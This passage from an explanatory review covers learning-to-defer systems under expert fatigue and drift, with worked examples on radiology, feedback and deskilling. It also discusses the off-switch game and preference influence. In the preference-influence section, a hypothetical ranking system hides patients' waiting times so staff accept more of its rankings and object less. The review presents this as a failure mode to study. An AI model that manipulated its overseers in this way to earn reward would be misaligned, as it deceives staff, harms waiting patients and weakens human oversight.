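| Chest X-rays, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |

All of these experts are simulated, though the accuracy curves for the photographs came from three real annotators, whom the researchers chose because their accuracy changed so much. Of the 2,571 annotators in the dataset, only 18 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session. When the researchers replayed the three annotators' actual answers, the recurrent network's gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the smallest of these could be due to chance.

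The X-ray test is more artificial. The researchers took the timing of the drift from a study of radiology residents' reports over the working week, and the range of accuracy, 69.5% to 88.5%, from individual radiologists. Drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. They call this a stress test. The test shows that the method can follow a large drift, but it also suggests that ordinary tiredness may often be too slight to affect who should read an X-ray.

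### How much does recent feedback help?

On the photographs, the recurrent network did nearly as well without feedback about the expert. Feedback added 0.36 points for the annotator with the sharp decline and less than 0.05 for the other two. The 0.36-point gain fell to 0.15 when outcomes arrived only every ten cases, to 0.27 when 30% of outcomes were wrong, and to 0.25 when three-quarters were missing. Most of the improvement came from learning when in a session the expert usually gets worse, which explains why a separate score for each step worked just as well. A hospital whose staff tire in a regular pattern might need little more than a schedule of when their performance drops.

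Feedback was more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern. It added between 0.20 and 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in accuracy that lasted five cases. But the network was unreliable in sessions longer than those it had trained on. When the expert's accuracy settled ten points below its last level in training, the network did 1.6 points worse for one annotator than the system that ignored time. The version with separate scores kept using its last score and never did worse than the standard system.

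In medicine, feedback could be delayed by far more than ten cases. A biopsy result may take days, and an interval cancer can appear two years after the mammogram. A hospital could get a quicker estimate of a radiologist's current accuracy by adding a few old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses to the day's worklist, much as Tailor and colleagues did to assess new experts before a shift. This would take some of the radiologists' time, and managers might use the records to monitor individual staff, a risk that *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* also raises.

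### Planning around fatigue

Deferral can itself cause drift, because every case that a person reads makes them more tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) therefore make the deferral rule depend on the number of cases, n, that the person has already read in the session. In their simulations, accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

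accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₀))).

Here n₀ is the number of cases after which half of the decline has happened, and k determines how steep the decline is. With a peak of 100%, a base of 70%, k = 0.1 and n₀ = 75, a person is right about 98% of the time after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

A system that accounts for this decline can save the person for the cases where they help most. Suppose a session has 50 moderately hard cases, on which the model is right 80% of the time, followed by 50 very hard ones, on which it is right 60% of the time. A person is right 90% of the time on their first 50 cases and 70% after that. The person is more accurate than the model at each point, so a rule based only on the current case gives them all 100, and they get 45 + 35 = 80 right. If the model decides the first 50 instead, the person is still fresh for the very hard cases,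 and the total is 40 + 45 = 85.

Zhang and colleagues train their rule by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision and penalties for handing over too many or too few cases. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its accuracy was 74.0% on CIFAR-100 photographs, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method, and 84.1% on images of colon tissue, compared with 83.2%. The rule's advantage on the photographs was 4.2 points when the simulated people tired quickly and 2.5 points when they hardly tired.

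Counting cases requires no feedback, so the system doesn't have to wait for biopsy results. But it can't tell from the count that a radiologist slept badly. The simulations also assume that every case is equally tiring, that nobody recovers during a session, and that tired people make random errors. In one test, Zhang and colleagues used a real pattern of fatigue, in which radiologists' recall on mammograms fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Their method still did best, though the expert was again simulated.

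### Deferring before a patient gets worse

Treatment adds another reason to plan ahead, because a decision today affects the patient's condition at the next visit. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare two courses of action at each step. In one, the model chooses today's treatment, and in the other, the clinician does. Both allow for handovers later. The system defers if

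P(value with the model today < value with the clinician today − c) > τ,

where c is the cost of a handover and τ is a threshold that the operator sets.

In their illustration, the system recommends that a patient continue taking pills, while the clinician would switch to an injection. If delaying the switch could cause lasting harm, the system should hand the decision to the clinician before the patient visibly gets worse. To estimate the probability that handing over now is better, it samples many plausible models of how patients' conditions develop. If handing over now is better under 70 of 100 models and the threshold τ is 60%, the system defers.

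Joshi and colleagues report that their method better balances long-term outcomes against the number of handovers on simulated and real data in which the course of illness changes over time. The method tracks changes in patients and learns from past records how clinicians act, but it isn't designed to detect that a particular clinician has become less accurate.

### The feedback trap

A deployed system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers. If the expert has a bad hour, the system may stop deferring and so get no evidence that the expert has recovered. The records can also understate the expert's ability because the deferred cases tend to be the hard ones, on which anyone would make more mistakes.

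Suppose the model is right 75% of the time and a tired radiologist 60%, so the system keeps every case. After lunch, the radiologist's accuracy returns to 90%. If the system still keeps every case, it will make an average of 15 more errors per 100 cases than the radiologist would. The system could instead send the radiologist five of the next 100 cases as a check. If the radiologist is still tired, this adds 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 errors on average. Five correct answers would be (0.9/0.6)⁵, or about 7.6, times as likely from a recovered radiologist as from a tired one.

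Duy, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, build this kind of exploration into learning. Their system handles one case at a time, with a set of available experts that can change, and learns only whether the option it chose was right. It sometimes picks at random among all the available options. The probability of doing so is at most one half and shrinks as the system gains experience; in the schedule they analyse, it is 10% at the 1,000th case and 1% at the millionth. The system also divides each outcome's weight by the probability of having chosen that option, so that rarely tried options don't have too little influence on training. An outcome with a 5% chance of being observed, for example, counts 20 times.

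Duy and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the system's average loss approaches that of the best single rule for the whole period. Halving their bound on the gap requires eight times as many cases. But if the experts change a lot, even the best single rule may perform poorly unless its input includes the time. In an experiment with 100,000 news articles and three simulated experts whose specialities drifted, the system kept sending articles to experts who were accurate on them. In a test on photographs with experts who did not drift, it reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a simple confidence threshold that chose experts at random.

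A hospital couldn't use this form of exploration unchanged. The news task had four categories and up to three available experts, so at least four in seven random choices were categories rather than experts. In medicine, those would be random diagnoses. Sending some extra cases to a qualified doctor is much safer, though it takes up the doctor's time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that learn to correct an expert's answers. Errors in what such a system learns affect both its current prediction and which experts it consults later.

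### Losing skill through lack of practice

Checking on an expert can reveal a decline, but it doesn't prevent one that the system causes by leaving the expert too little practice. Some evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors detect polyps. In examinations performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

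The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. The AI also assisted the doctors rather than deciding cases alone, so this is indirect evidence about deferral. Still, a doctor who never sees routine cases gets less practice on them than one who reads them with AI help.

A tired radiologist needs fewer cases, but one who is out of practice may need more. A rule that defers less to people when their accuracy falls could deprive them of practice, which would lower their accuracy further and leave them with even fewer cases. No one seems to have measured this effect in a working deferral system. The method of Zhang and colleagues lets an operator set both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the person. They use these limits to control coverage, but a hospital could also set the minimum high enough to maintain its doctors' skills.

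### When a change of values looks like an error

Methods for expert drift treat the correct answers as fixed, so a change of values can look like a loss of accuracy. In the earlier kidney example, someone who used to choose patient A 88% of the time now chooses A 38% of the time. If the system still counts A as correct, the person's accuracy seems to have fallen from 88% to 38%. A rule that adapts to fatigue would then ask this person less often, even though this is when the system most needs their answers.

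### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about what someone wants can be a reason to let them decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple model. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let the human veto it.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. If the human knows which value is correct, they will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which is 4.8 more than acting immediately.

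In general, the gain from deferring to the human is the expected harm prevented by a veto or the expected benefit lost by switching off, whichever is smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The last column of the table shows how often a fallible human must judge correctly for asking to be at least as good as acting, if the human is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

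| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a reliable human | Gain from asking | Accuracy the human needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 56% |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9.0 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.90 | 0.12 | 99% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 100% |

If the good and bad outcomes were equally large, the accuracy in the last column would equal the chance that the action is good. This would give the familiar rule of deferring when q is at least p.

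Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. They also modelled a human who mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

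The model covers one decision, and the human's preferences don't change during it. If someone's preferences had changed since a survey, a veto would still protect them, provided that the system asked. But the system defers only when it is uncertain enough about what the person wants, so its estimate has to be up to date. Suppose it uses old answers to estimate a 99% chance that the person would approve, when the true chance is now 60%. By its estimate, asking would gain only 0.12. If asking carries a penalty of 0.5, the system acts alone and misses an average net gain of 4.3.

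### Preferences that the system can influence

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences but can't change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, drops this assumption. In their model, a person's preferences can change from one step to the next, and the AI's actions can affect how. They showed that if developers train a system as though preferences were fixed, they may reward it for changing people in ways they wouldn't want.

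Suppose a system ranks patients and earns one point whenever staff accept its ranking. The staff care about long waits and accept 70% of its rankings. If the screen stops showing waiting times, they gradually stop thinking about them and accept 90%. Over 1,000 rankings, the system earns 900 points by hiding the waits, compared with 700 by showing them. Perhaps only half of the new rankings would be acceptable by the values the staff held at the start. The system would also get fewer objections, become more confident, and ask for help less often.

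Always judging a system by people's original values would avoid rewarding it for changing them, but it would also rule out legitimate learning. Judging it only by their later values would approve any influence that succeeded. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences. Each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious, and they concluded there may be no straightforward solution. Having the system plan less far ahead can help somewhat, because the benefits of influencing people often take time to appear.

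### Updating old preferences

Giving recent answers more weight is the easiest remedy to add to an existing system. Suppose someone answers 60 questions a month and each month's answers count half as much as the next month's. However long the survey runs, the model has about as much information as it would from 180 equally weighted answers. Discounting older answers faster lets the model follow changes more closely but makes it more sensitive to a single bad day. Son and colleagues tested a method of this kind on language models with simulated changes in preference. Keswani and colleagues discuss that method but did not test it on their own data.

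Giving old answers less weight doesn't help if the system gets no new ones, and a confident system may never ask for any. Asking again on a schedule avoids this because the system then asks regardless of its confidence. Choices the system can easily predict are best for detecting a change, because answers to close choices vary even when the person hasn't changed.

In the kidney example, suppose the system asks about five pairs of patients similar to A and B, and treats two or fewer choices of the A-type patient as a sign of change. This rule would wrongly flag someone whose preferences have not changed 1.4% of the time, and would correctly flag someone who has changed as much as the person in the example 72% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested a schedule of such checks in a deferral system. The kidney surveys lasted about two weeks at most, so they give little guidance on whether a hospital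 should ask again every month or every five years.

A system can tell from people's new choices that something has changed, but not why. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also collecting people's reasons, which could help to tell whether a choice changed because of reflection or fatigue. They did not test whether reasons improve a model, and people's accounts of their own decisions only partly matched their choices. It might be more reliable to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to participants who prefer to weigh many facts in every case.

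A system could also defer whenever a new answer conflicts with an old one, but it would have to allow for some inconsistency from people who haven't changed. Suppose one person in 20 has changed as much as the person in the example. Someone who hasn't changed contradicts the system's 88% prediction 12% of the time, and someone who has changed contradicts it 62% of the time. One contradiction raises the probability of a change from 5% to about 21%, and a second raises it to about 58%. The system could reasonably ask again after the first and leave similar choices to the person after the second. This rule also seems to be untested with real people. The closest evidence is from Liang and colleagues, whose simulated household agents adapted much better to new preferences when users corrected their mistakes.

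One participant's change of mind shouldn't move patients up or down a ranking that applies to everyone. A hospital could instead survey a panel again every year and rank the patients currently waiting twice, once with the old weights and once with the new. If the two lists differed substantially, the people responsible for the original weights would have to choose between them.
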